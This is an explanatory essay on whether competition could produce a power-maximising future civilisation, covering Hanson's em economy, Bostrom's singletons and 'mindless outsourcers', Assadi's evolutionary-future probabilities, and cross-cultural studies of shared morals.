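# Could a power-maximising future civilisation violate widely held moral sensibilities, and how should such outcomes be judged?

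## What is a power-maximising civilisation, and why might it shock us?

A power-maximising civilisation is a hypothetical society that puts growth, resources and influence ahead of everything else. Economists and philosophers who study the very long-term future have discussed the idea since the late 1990s, mostly when writing about space colonisation and minds that run on computers. They worry that whoever is best at gaining and keeping power will tend to shape the future, and that these winners may not care about happiness, friendship, beauty or mercy. Enough competition might leave a rich, clever and enormous civilisation that most people alive today would find repellent, though not everyone in the debate thinks this would make it a bad one.

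"Power" here means the general ability to bring about what one wants, through resources, force, knowledge, numbers or influence. No single scale ranks every agent by it. In a July 2025 talk on the subject, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith remarked that a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. The definition also becomes circular for an agent that wants only power, because what it wants is the ability to get what it wants. In practice, authors use more concrete measures. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, looks at how fast colonists spread from star to star. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, looks at fitness, meaning success at leaving descendants or copies. These measures can conflict. A colonist who burns up a solar system to reach the next one slightly sooner spreads faster but leaves little for any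 descendants who stay behind.

### Seeking power, prizing it, and simply ending up with it

Something has instrumental value for a person when it serves as a means to something else, and final value when the person values it for its own sake. Money has instrumental value for a woman saving for a house, but final value for a miser who loves to watch his balance grow. Their bank statements may look identical until she finds the right house. A neighbour who dislikes shopping can grow just as rich without caring about wealth at all.

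Almost any agent with large plans has a reason to seek power as a means. A founder of hospitals needs energy and raw materials, and so does a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in this literature. Sooner or later both will want to stop gathering resources and start building. A power maximiser in the strict sense never reaches that point, because it wants growth, resources and influence for their own sake. Carlsmith argued that two rivals who want a galaxy's resources for some further purpose both lose if they waste those resources in a race, so each has a reason to agree to slow down, whereas an agent that values the race itself has no such reason.

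Selection for power is different, and it doesn't require anyone to want power. Bostrom's example is human reproduction. All of our ancestors had children, yet hardly anyone wants offspring in the abstract. A man who did would donate to as many sperm banks as possible. People instead inherited desires for sex and for raising children, which once led to large families but, with contraception, often no longer do.

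Bostrom thinks that this mismatch would shrink if technology and social organisation froze in their present state. He suggests that people could come to want descendants directly or develop an instinctive aversion to birth control, or that a culture of large families could spread faster than genes do. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, averaged nine children per woman in the 1953 study that Bostrom cites, because they opposed birth control and considered high fertility a divine blessing. Someone who looked only at the population figures could not have distinguished them from people who valued multiplying for its own sake.

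So we can infer little about what an agent wants from its success at gaining power. Carlsmith suspects that intense competition would change this by favouring agents that value power for its own sake, since they waste nothing on other ends. Humans provide only weak support for that suspicion, because our long history of selection for reproduction hasn't produced a general wish for descendants. It might be more plausible for minds that their owners can edit at will.

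### Ems, singletons and the Malthusian condition

Many of the scenarios assume that the future's main inhabitants will be digital minds, which run on computers. One kind is a working copy of a human brain, which Hanson calls an "em" and most other authors call an "upload". Bostrom describes how technicians might make one by freezing a brain, slicing it, scanning the slices, using software to reconstruct the neurons and their connections, and running the resulting model on a large enough computer. An em could duplicate itself almost at once, and the duplicate would not have to go through childhood.

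Fast copying matters because it could lead to the Malthusian condition, in which population grows until average income falls to subsistence. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has risen for two centuries partly because human beings reproduce slowly and, in rich countries, want few children. Bostrom says an em population could double in days or less. At one doubling a week, a single em would become about 4.5 quadrillion in a year. Settling space would not help for long. A civilisation that expands in all directions at the speed of light gains new resources at a rate roughly proportional to *t*², where *t* is the time since it set out, and exponential population growth eventually overtakes that rate.

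Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere share and enforce. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so it could hold more power than anyone in history without wanting more. Bostrom is interested in singletons because he is concerned for what he calls eudaemonic agents, beings that retain conscious experience and pursue activities that are worthwhile in themselves. He doubts that such beings could succeed in open competition, and he thinks a singleton could protect them.

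### Shocking and bad

Widely held moral sensibilities are the quick moral reactions that most people share before they apply any argument or theory, such as horror at cruelty or indignation when the strong abandon the weak. A person's idealised values are the ones they would hold after fuller information, clearer thought and longer reflection. The two can conflict in the same person. Someone may recoil from a practice when they first hear of it, then approve of it after thinking about it for a year.

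An outcome is shocking if people's first reaction is to recoil from it, and bad if there is good reason to regret it, whatever anyone feels. In vitro fertilisation shocked many people in the 1970s but has since given millions of couples the children they wanted. Hardly anyone was shocked by leaded petrol, although drivers used it for decades and its exhaust harmed children's brains. Even a philosopher who thinks badness ultimately depends on human attitudes can accept this distinction, by tying badness to idealised values rather than first reactions.

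How shocking an imagined future seems can be a poor guide to how bad it is. Many people would be shocked to learn that machines had replaced biological humans. Bostrom does not count that as the catastrophe, since it seems to him to make no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. He fears a society of intricate and productive machines in which nothing is conscious. A visitor could admire the engineering of such a society and notice nothing wrong.

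People who picture the same future can also judge it in opposite ways. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander considers a world of billions or trillions of roughly human-sized agents, probably digital, locked in brutal Malthusian competition. Alexander reports that Hanson tends to regard that future as not necessarily so bad. Alexander thinks Hanson is crazy and has told him so. Their disagreement is only partly about values. Alexander feels sure that agents who could edit their own and one another's minds would end up without love, family, art or hobbies, because none of these is maximally productive. Someone who shared all his values but expected these things to survive could be much less alarmed.

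A future isn't bad merely because nobody chose it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and adds that such a future might still be worth choosing. The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the permanent loss of much of the future's potential value through competitive pressure. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would amount to value erosion, because that depends on how good or bad that future turned out to be.

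### How the concern developed

Hanson came to the subject through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Several astronomers had supposed that any civilisation old enough to spread through the galaxy must have outgrown aggression. One of them, Michael Papagiannis, expected the survivors to be "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". In a paper he announced in March 1998, Hanson sought to replace such hunches with an economic model. In his model, if colonists differ in what they value, nobody can enforce a claim to an unvisited star, and the wave of settlement travels for long enough, the colonists at the front will be the ones who do whatever it takes to stay there. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire. He granted that his assumptions were not the only reasonable ones.

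Bostrom, who circulated a first draft in May 2001, focused on the inner lives of whoever wins rather than the speed of colonists. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that because evolution has led to consciousness, language and rising living standards, it will go on leading somewhere good. He described possible futures that grow steadily more complex while losing everything people value. He did not predict that this would happen, but argued that we should be agnostic rather than confident about where evolution will lead.

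Hanson (2008) returned to the space frontier and asked which "personalities" would prevail among humanity's descendants. By personalities he meant strategies, goals, plans and other tendencies taken together, so the term covers both agents who want power and those who merely behave in ways that bring it. He argued that the answer depends on how strongly those descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

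In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) applied the argument to life on Earth. He used Moloch, the child-devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as an emblem for what he called multipolar traps, in which a competitor can gain an edge by giving up something valuable. Those who refuse fall behind, and once everyone has made the same sacrifice, nobody has an edge and the valuable thing is lost. In an arms race, one of his examples, each country buys missiles because its neighbours have, and the missiles sit unused in their silos.

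Carlsmith objected in 2025 that Alexander's essay had treated two separate problems as one. The first is negative-sum competition, in which every participant would be better off under an available agreement and so has a reason to want it. The second arises if kinder values are an inherent disadvantage, so that those who hold them cannot simply copy a ruthless rival's methods. The claim that they can is known as the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith considers the second problem harder.

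Carlsmith's main example was an agent that wants only to grow and consume, which he, like some earlier writers, called a "locust". He admitted during the talk that the word was biased, and in answer to a question he said that he regretted it and suggested "power maximizer" instead. The change matters because "locust" invites disgust at a pest before anyone has asked what these beings are like. Carlsmith himself thought that they would probably have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might well be conscious. "Power maximizer" is also slanted, because it suggests a deliberate aim, and selection can produce power-maximising behaviour without one.

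These writers know one another's work well. Hanson thanked Bostrom for comments on the 1998 paper, Bostrom thanked Hanson for comments on the 2004 one, and Assadi thanked both Hanson and Dafoe. Their shared belief that competition could remake the future is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. The belief also rests on models, historical analogies and thought experiments, because nobody has observed a civilisation on this scale.

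### Three questions to keep apart

Whether competition could produce a power-maximising future is a question for economics, physics and the theory of selection, and it can be studied without taking a moral position. Whether such a future would be bad is an ethical question, but answering it requires a fairly detailed description of that future. Whether anyone should resist it depends on the answers to both questions and on what people would have to give up to resist it.

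Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone might think a power-maximising future likely and welcome it, or think it dreadful and still prefer it to the measures that would prevent it. Bostrom argues that if evolution's default course is bad, only a singleton could change it, but he warns that a singleton could also become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. He treats the choice of present policies as a separate matter. Assadi is similarly cautious, arguing that value erosion may be impossible to stop and that trying to stop it may bring serious risks of its own.

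## How could competition lead to a future that nobody chose?

An evolutionary future can arrive without anybody planning it, because selection works on any population whose members differ (variation), pass their differences on to their children or copies (inheritance), and multiply at different rates because of some of those differences (differential growth). The faster-growing type then makes up a larger share of each new generation, whether the members are bacteria, families, companies or ems.

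Under competition, traits that slow growth become rarer, even if everyone likes them. Bostrom imagines uploads that can hire outside software for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves must compete for a living with rivals that outsource them, and over time they lose out. Bostrom admits that the hired modules might never fit together well enough for this to happen. But if they did, self-sufficient minds could disappear without any upload wanting that.

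### How fast a small advantage adds up

A short formula from population genetics gives the speed:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × (1 + *s*)ᵗ

Here *p*₀ is a type's share of the population at the start, *p* is its share after *t* generations, and *s* is its growth advantage per generation. The left side is the ratio of that type to everyone else. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, explains that this ratio grows exponentially as long as *s* stays constant, so the share follows an S-shaped curve.

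Suppose a type starts at 1 per cent of the population and grows 1 per cent faster than the rest each generation. Its ratio to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and must reach 1 to 1 for it to make up half the population. So 1.01ᵗ must equal 99, and *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.01, or about 460 generations. The early growth is easy to miss, since the type still has less than 3 per cent of the population after 100 generations. It has about 17 per cent after 300 generations and 99 per cent after about 920.

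At 25 years per generation, humans take about 11,500 years to go through 460 generations, which is roughly the time since people began to farm. Ems that copied themselves once a week would take less than nine years.

The formula fails when the advantage changes over time, so its predictions for a million years ahead shouldn't be trusted. Chevin describes a case in which two types grow at different rates but can reach the same maximum population. The faster-growing type's advantage then shrinks towards zero as the environment fills up. An advantage can also depend on how common a type is. Thieves do well among honest people but badly among other thieves, so neither type necessarily takes over.

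### What evolved descendants might want

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know in plain and abstract terms that they value having more descendants. He calls this "one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions I know".

His reasoning starts from the jumble of habits and desires that people have now. In our ancestors' environments, those desires led to roughly the same behaviour as accurate beliefs combined with a wish for many descendants. In other environments they may not, as happened with contraception. A mind that had to cope with many changing environments would do better to hold the goal of having many descendants explicitly, because it could then work out how to pursue that goal in each new situation.

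Hanson thinks the prediction holds for biological and artificial descendants alike, and under almost any government. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who gained influence over it, just as it would favour those who pleased an autocrat. He thinks the only way to avoid this is to nearly halt evolution, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation. He considers that not worth it, because a civilisation that stopped changing might slowly decay.

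He softened the prediction on the day he published it, adding that there might be many equilibria, including some in which the best reproducers also happen to serve other values, although such an arrangement might be hard to maintain. He softened it further in *More On Evolved Values*, where he compared the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression rather than to make decisions. An evolved agent might know unconsciously that it wants long-term influence while consciously and sincerely professing other ideals, partly to show which allies it stood with. Different coalitions would profess different ideals, so our descendants' stated values could be closer to ours than he had first thought.

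This changes what descendants would profess more than what they would do. Hanson notes that this gap must narrow when others can watch an agent's decisions closely. Digital minds might be able to inspect one another in great detail, and it is hard to guess whether that would make them live up to their ideals or drop them.

An economic model underlies claims of this kind. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) studies an economy in steady growth whose population size is determined within the model. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People behave as if they were maximising the sum of well-being per head across present and future generations, without discounting later ones. Their preferences for work and saving vary with their surroundings.

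Agents with different aims can behave identically, so a model of agents who act "as if" they had a certain aim supports Hanson's view of how evolved agents would behave, but not his view of what they would consciously want. The model also describes the end point of selection, but not how long selection takes to reach it. *Natural selection and saving*, a blog post on the model, points to a problem with the model's historical explanation. Hansson and Stuart suggest that harsh winters selected for hard-working savers, which might explain why cold regions escaped the Malthusian condition first. But harsh regions in the model have few people, while Malthusian economies with advanced technology have many. The post suggests that the two might be consistent if the preferences formed when people first settled those regions and then hardly changed as the population grew.

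Competition in such models need not favour monstrous agents. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) drew on this work and on a paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who had found that selection among investors favours patience, caution about risk and accurate beliefs. He predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". Bayesians revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability. Hanson contrasted these agents with the impatient, optimistic young men who dominate science fiction.

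### Why present prosperity might be temporary

Bostrom argues that we live in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", a period in which evolved dispositions no longer fit their surroundings. Over the last two hundred years, slow human reproduction and the wish for small families have limited population growth while the economy grew. Both limits could be temporary, so this period doesn't show that selection has stopped shaping us.

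The desire for small families could weaken through selection alone. Bostrom cites research in which Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. If children always inherited a 20 per cent advantage, a group with that advantage would grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 25 generations, by the formula above. But children leave their parents' religion and ignore their parents' advice about family size. In a 2023 Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi said he was unsure that high-fertility groups such as the Amish would come to dominate. He recommended a paper arguing that inherited fertility is not enough to guarantee long-term population growth.

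Fast copying would remove the biological limit on population growth. It would also make a general preference for small families nearly useless, because such a preference protects a population only if almost nobody can opt out of it. If 99 per cent of ems refused to copy themselves and the remaining 1 per cent doubled every week, the copiers would outnumber everyone else within seven weeks.

Economic growth could not keep pace with copying. Suppose output doubled every four weeks, far faster than any economy has grown, while the population doubled every week. After twelve weeks, output would have grown 8-fold and the number of ems 4,096-fold, so average income would have fallen to 1/512 of its starting level. Bostrom points out that a welfare programme promising every em a minimum income would soon go bankrupt unless it also limited copying. Without such a limit, income would fall until ems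 could no longer afford to copy themselves so often.

Assadi also describes a slower process that doesn't depend on ems. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence. In the interview he credited Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, with the idea that the laws of nature limit how well most tasks can be done, so technical progress must slow as people approach that limit. He was careful not to describe today's world as Malthusian. He thinks the mistaken belief that it is has done great harm, and gave China's one-child policy as an example.

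### Did anyone choose farming?

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations. When growing groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether this should happen. According to *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution*, the shift to cereals took several thousand years and began with individuals gathering wild grain.

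Whether people would have wanted the result also matters for Assadi's purposes. He cites evidence that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Much of the evidence comes from bones and teeth. Malnutrition or illness in childhood can interrupt the growth of tooth enamel and leave permanent defects. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* reports earlier work on the Nile Basin in which the frequency of these defects rose from about 40 to about 70 per cent when agriculture arrived. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured the skeletons of 407 men and women from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth after the transition, followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

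Shorter skeletons are weaker evidence than they seem. Ancient DNA in *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* indicates that European hunter-gatherers were genetically predisposed to be tall, and that this predisposition fell sharply when farming arrived. Some of the drop in stature may therefore reflect a change in ancestry rather than worse food. The pattern also varies by region. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* describes a decline in height as usual, with occasional exceptions, while *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* emphasises a "mosaic" in which foragers and farmers in many regions differed less than older studies suggested.

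Foragers did not live in comfort either. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* puts their life expectancy at 20 to 40 years. Overall, farming probably worsened health in many places while increasing the number of people. The population could grow despite worse health because settled women have children at shorter intervals, as *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* notes. A way of life can therefore spread by producing more people, even when each of them is worse off.

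Assadi conceded in the interview that the example might be wrong and that no early farmer left an account of the decision. Whether a forager would have chosen farming could also depend on how much of the future they were shown. They might well refuse after seeing the next thousand years, but accept after seeing ten thousand years that ended with vaccines and anaesthetics. The example better supports the claim that competition can transform human life without anyone deciding that it should.

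### Three conditions that could leave room for choice

Assadi argues that people could avoid repeating this on a larger scale if they had a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. Any one of these could be enough, though none guarantees success.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. None has ever existed, although political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers. Assadi thinks one might form by agreement or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar leap by a country that already had 15 per cent could leave it with nearly all of the world's output. The government would have to last, since even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time for which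 the Earth can support life. It would also bring its own dangers.

Strong multilateral coordination would let separate powers restrain one another without a ruler. Assadi takes an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. The fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and assigned them by lot. Each boat then moved to the next spot every day. Anyone who cheated would be in someone else's spot, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves.

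States find this harder, because they hide their strength and cannot easily bind themselves to agreements. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed resources accordingly. The stronger country may use its new resources to demand more next year. Large deposits held in escrow might discourage that, and so might jointly built machines that enforced the treaty. But rivals would have to trust the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking software for nuclear inspections that would secretly accept fake warheads. The winning program could pass off an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead.

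A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, since a group that nobody can conquer can ignore its competitors. Before ships could reach them, the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents. Something similar might happen in space, where the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies in tens of billions of years. Until then, groups with other aims might have to compete hard and postpone those aims.

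### Putting numbers on it

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He doesn't recommend any particular numbers. Those below are illustrative, except for one in the third row, which comes from a reader of Carlsmith's 2025 talk who put the chance of defence dominance in space at perhaps 80 per cent.

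| View of the future | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic about all three | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 45% |
| Unsure | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 21% |
| Unsure, but expects strong defence | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8% |
| Fairly optimistic about each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

These figures assume that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses control to machines first. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one or the other happens, the 21 per cent figure falls to about 19 per cent.

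Assadi concludes that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. That is correct, but the last row shows that a person can be that confident without being certain of any single condition. Being 80 per cent sure at each step is enough to bring the bound below 1 per cent.

The steps also affect one another. Strong defences make conquest harder, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defence is strong. But a world that has failed to unite might also contain deep hostilities that make treaties harder. Someone who estimates the three probabilities separately and multiplies them will miss both effects.

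### Would an unchosen future then be inevitable?

The formula gives a valid lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three conditions are missing. Assadi said in the interview that he could not see how anyone would avoid one in that case. A reader who thought it only 50% likely in that case would have to halve every figure in the table.

Even if nobody can steer the world, it will not necessarily end up where almost nobody would have steered it. Assadi's definition requires an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen, yet he told Hear This Idea that he was mainly interested in whether choice is possible at all, and he accepted that an undirected process might by coincidence produce something people would have chosen. In his keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge traced human values themselves back to Malthusian competition, which gives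 some reason to take that possibility seriously.

Competition might also fail to push steadily in any direction. Assadi observes that generals can be accused of fighting the last war only because each war differs from the one before. When technology changes quickly, no practice has time to take over before conditions change again. He expects selection to grow strong again if progress slows. That is plausible, but a civilisation that kept inventing things could go on changing without a steady direction for a very long time.

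*On the emergence of history's reins* raises a different difficulty for Assadi's premise. It describes a possible "Choice Transition", after which deliberate steering of history would be strong enough to control which new forces arise. This requires a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition that can see far ahead, cares about the distant future and can coordinate. It need not be a single ruler, since a well-informed liberal democracy or a robust enough ideology might manage it. If a widely shared ideology counts as strong coordination, Assadi's premise becomes very hard to refute, but only because almost any successful steering would then satisfy one of his conditions.

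Foresight matters as much as agreement. Many people like to eat meat, and markets have met that demand with factory farms that many find repugnant. A world government with all the power it needed might still drift into a future nobody chose if it could not anticipate such results. Assadi recognises this problem but does not account for it, which is one reason his figure is a minimum.

### Costly customs and lasting institutions

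Much human behaviour doesn't seem to be driven by competition. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi notes that nuclear power is generally safer. These restrictions arguably increase pollution and reduce output. Some political constitutions and many features of the world's religions have endured without any obvious competitive advantage. John Adams predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years".

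All this shows that decisions can shape events for centuries, but it is weaker evidence about longer periods. If a custom reduced its followers' growth by 1 per cent per generation, they would fall only slightly behind other groups in 200 years, or eight human generations. Wealth also helps such customs survive. A rich country can afford an expensive rule about power stations, while a village on the edge of starvation may not survive a rule that restricts its food. These customs might last indefinitely if incomes stayed high, but present experience would be a poor guide if incomes fell to subsistence.

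### Could values be copied without error?

The most serious challenge to the argument is that technology could preserve values exactly. Human values drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi suggests that artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people, might not have this problem. Such systems would not need to age, and they could use error correction to store complicated values indefinitely. If their goals did drift, someone could restore an earlier version. Values might then "decouple" from competition, so that winning and losing no longer changed what anybody wanted.

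Competition can change which values are common even if every machine copies its values exactly. Exact copying prevents new values from appearing, but selection can also act on existing differences, and it does so more effectively when values are inherited faithfully. If 99 per cent of the first machines had kind values and 1 per cent had values that made them grow 1 per cent faster per generation, the kind machines would still fall to half the population after about 460 generations, even though every machine inherited its values intact. Competition would stop favouring some values over others only if values also made no difference to growth. A patient agent might keep its values from slowing its growth by competing as hard as its rivals now and using its gains to pursue those values later, provided that it could keep the gains.

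An agent that insists on passing on its exact values may be at a disadvantage, because it has to check every new design before handing over power, and the most capable designs may be the hardest to check. A rival that accepts any powerful successor can skip these checks. Countries have often founded colonies that later broke away, and some of those colonies spread their founders' language and customs much further than obedient ones might have. The size of this disadvantage depends on how easily future minds can verify one another's values, which nobody knows.

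If preservation did work, the choice of values would belong to whoever set them first. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future as long as some group of humans decided the machines' goals. By that standard, a few hundred people could choose for everyone else, and most of humanity might have no more say than the foragers had.

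## Which features of such a world would most people find shocking?

A future can shock most people only if most people share some moral reactions, and anthropologists have long disagreed about whether they do. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for shared morals in written descriptions of 60 societies. Their results give a rough measure of which morals are "widely held".

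They theorise that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which are situations where everyone involved can gain. They used game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, to derive seven kinds of behaviour that they expected every society to praise: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

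The 60 societies, which range from the Maasai to the Highland Scots, come from a sample that anthropologists built to represent humanity as a whole. Each has at least 1,200 pages of reliable description, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. Curry and colleagues gathered 3,460 paragraphs about morals from 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that seemed relevant. This left 962 cases in which a text presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad, and in 961 of them the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one.

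That near-unanimity is partly a result of the scoring, which counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The readers also could not measure how strongly people held a value or which value took priority when two conflicted, though they had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey to 256 societies, using software to count words, such as "clan", "alliance" or "birthright", that are associated with each moral. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each moral appeared.

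| Moral | 60 societies, human readers | Same 60, software | 196 others, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (software also counts generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The human figure for fairness is so low partly because the readers counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, and ignored general praise for sharing. The software, by contrast, counts too broadly. In the original sample, it marked 579 paragraphs as being about family values, while the human readers found 138. It also can't distinguish praise for helping one's family from condemnation of it. The follow-up is therefore decent evidence that the other 196 societies talk about much the same things as the first 60, but it adds little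 evidence about whether they approve of them.

### Who the shared morals leave out

None of the seven categories covers kindness to strangers, animals or artificial minds, and some favour insiders. The scoring guide lists giving one's own group preferential treatment as an example of group loyalty, and not stealing "from your group at least" under property.

The study by Curry and colleagues also has no separate category for cruelty. In a comment printed with it, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that hitting someone is a basic moral violation everywhere, and that even the youngest babies researchers can test seem to disapprove of it. Curry and colleagues replied with a prediction that people judge harm by its context, condemning unprovoked attacks, approving of punishment and self-defence, and regarding some harm in war or in competition for mates as neutral. They had not yet tested this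 prediction.

There is good evidence that people nearly everywhere would object to a society that abandoned its children or betrayed its friends. Their reaction to the mistreatment of a computer program is much less certain, because it would depend on whether they saw the program as something that can be mistreated at all.

### A rich society with nobody in it

The world Bostrom calls "the mindless outsourcers" might not violate any of the seven morals. It is the end result of uploads hiring outside software for one mental task after another. Bostrom adds that modules built to a common standard could work with more partners and so earn more, which would push the whole economy towards standard parts. Some modules might earn money by translating between rival standards. Eventually there might be single modules and vast colonies of modules, but no place for a mind organised like a human one.

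Bostrom argues that such a world could be empty by considering how we treat things larger and smaller than a person. We don't usually think a company has feelings beyond those of its staff, and we close it down without remorse when it no longer serves anyone. We also don't think a surgeon harms the part of a brain that causes epilepsy by removing it. If only things in between can be conscious, and competition eliminates them all, no one is left. Bostrom describes the result as, in a sense, "an uninhabited society", which could have enormous wealth and technical skill but nobody to benefit from them.

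The modules could honour every contract and respect one another's property. Such a world could also arise without cruelty, since each upload might have given up its abilities voluntarily, a few at a time. Unlike a murder, this would have no victim or culprit. Many people would probably find such a world eerie at first rather than outrageous, and would be horrified only after thinking about it.

### All work and no fun

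In Bostrom's other scenario, the inhabitants are still conscious but have lost most of what makes life enjoyable. People like jokes, dancing, friendship and sport for their own sake. The dispositions behind these pleasures were useful to our ancestors, but Bostrom sees no reason to be confident that they will remain useful. The most successful activity in future might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" devoted to improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

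Suppose two kinds of em are equally good at their job, but one works 16 hours a day while the other works 15 and plays music for an hour. The first kind produces about 7 per cent more. If it can turn all of that extra output into copies of itself, the formula from population genetics implies that it will grow from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 71 generations. The ems that play music might be happier throughout. This is a possibility rather than a forecast, since Bostrom considers reasons why some playful behaviour might survive.

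A world like this would offend shared morals more directly than an empty one, because it would lose friendship and the care of children, among other things. It would also have inhabitants whom an outsider could pity.

### The society in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed picture of a competitive future. Hanson assumes that brain emulations ("ems") become cheap, perhaps within a century, while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out how ems would live.

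Wages would fall close to the cost of staying alive. Suppose the hardware for an em costs 1 dollar an hour to rent and a job pays 10 dollars. Someone can copy a suitable worker, offer to do the job for 9 dollars and still make a large profit, and others can then undercut that offer. Hanson expects that once people have scanned about 1,000 humans who compete for jobs, and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. In a passage of the book reprinted by Econlib, he writes that even the most skilled ems could be as plentiful as any other kind, so the usual wage premium for being smarter or healthier should mostly vanish.

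In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that most ems in this economy would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". The copies of one person would form a clan and share a name, such as John. Hanson forecasts that the 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of the wages and discriminate against less common ones. Their members would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic champions and heads of state. They would tend to be married, religious, conscientious and fond of early mornings, because such people are more productive.

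These workers might work 12 hours a day by their own clocks. They would typically think 1,000 times as fast as a human, so a calendar year would feel like a thousand years to them. Hanson expects most of them to live in a few hot, crowded cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the space. But most would work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in very beautiful virtual surroundings. Their poverty need not involve hunger, dirt, sickness or physical pain.

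Copies that Hanson calls "spurs" would do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires before the day is over. An em accountant with ten clients could make ten spurs, have each of them audit one client for an hour, and read their reports. Each spur would begin with all the accountant's memories, including those of a childhood and a marriage. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the original would miss whatever it would have learned by doing the work. He expects ems to regard the end of a spur as something they have chosen not to remember, rather than as a death.

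Longer-lived ems would have useful careers lasting perhaps a century in their own experience. After that, their minds would be too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and they would retire and run at a much slower speed, which costs very little. Whole teams might start together, socialise almost entirely with one another, and end or retire together.

Biological humans would have no jobs, but as a group they would be rich because they would initially own everything the new economy grew from. Their wealth would grow quickly, though their share of the total would shrink. Hanson expects ems to be grateful to them but not to respect them. Humans could also lose their wages without ems. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a rough guess of a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall that low within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, but notes that people could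 still live well on other income.

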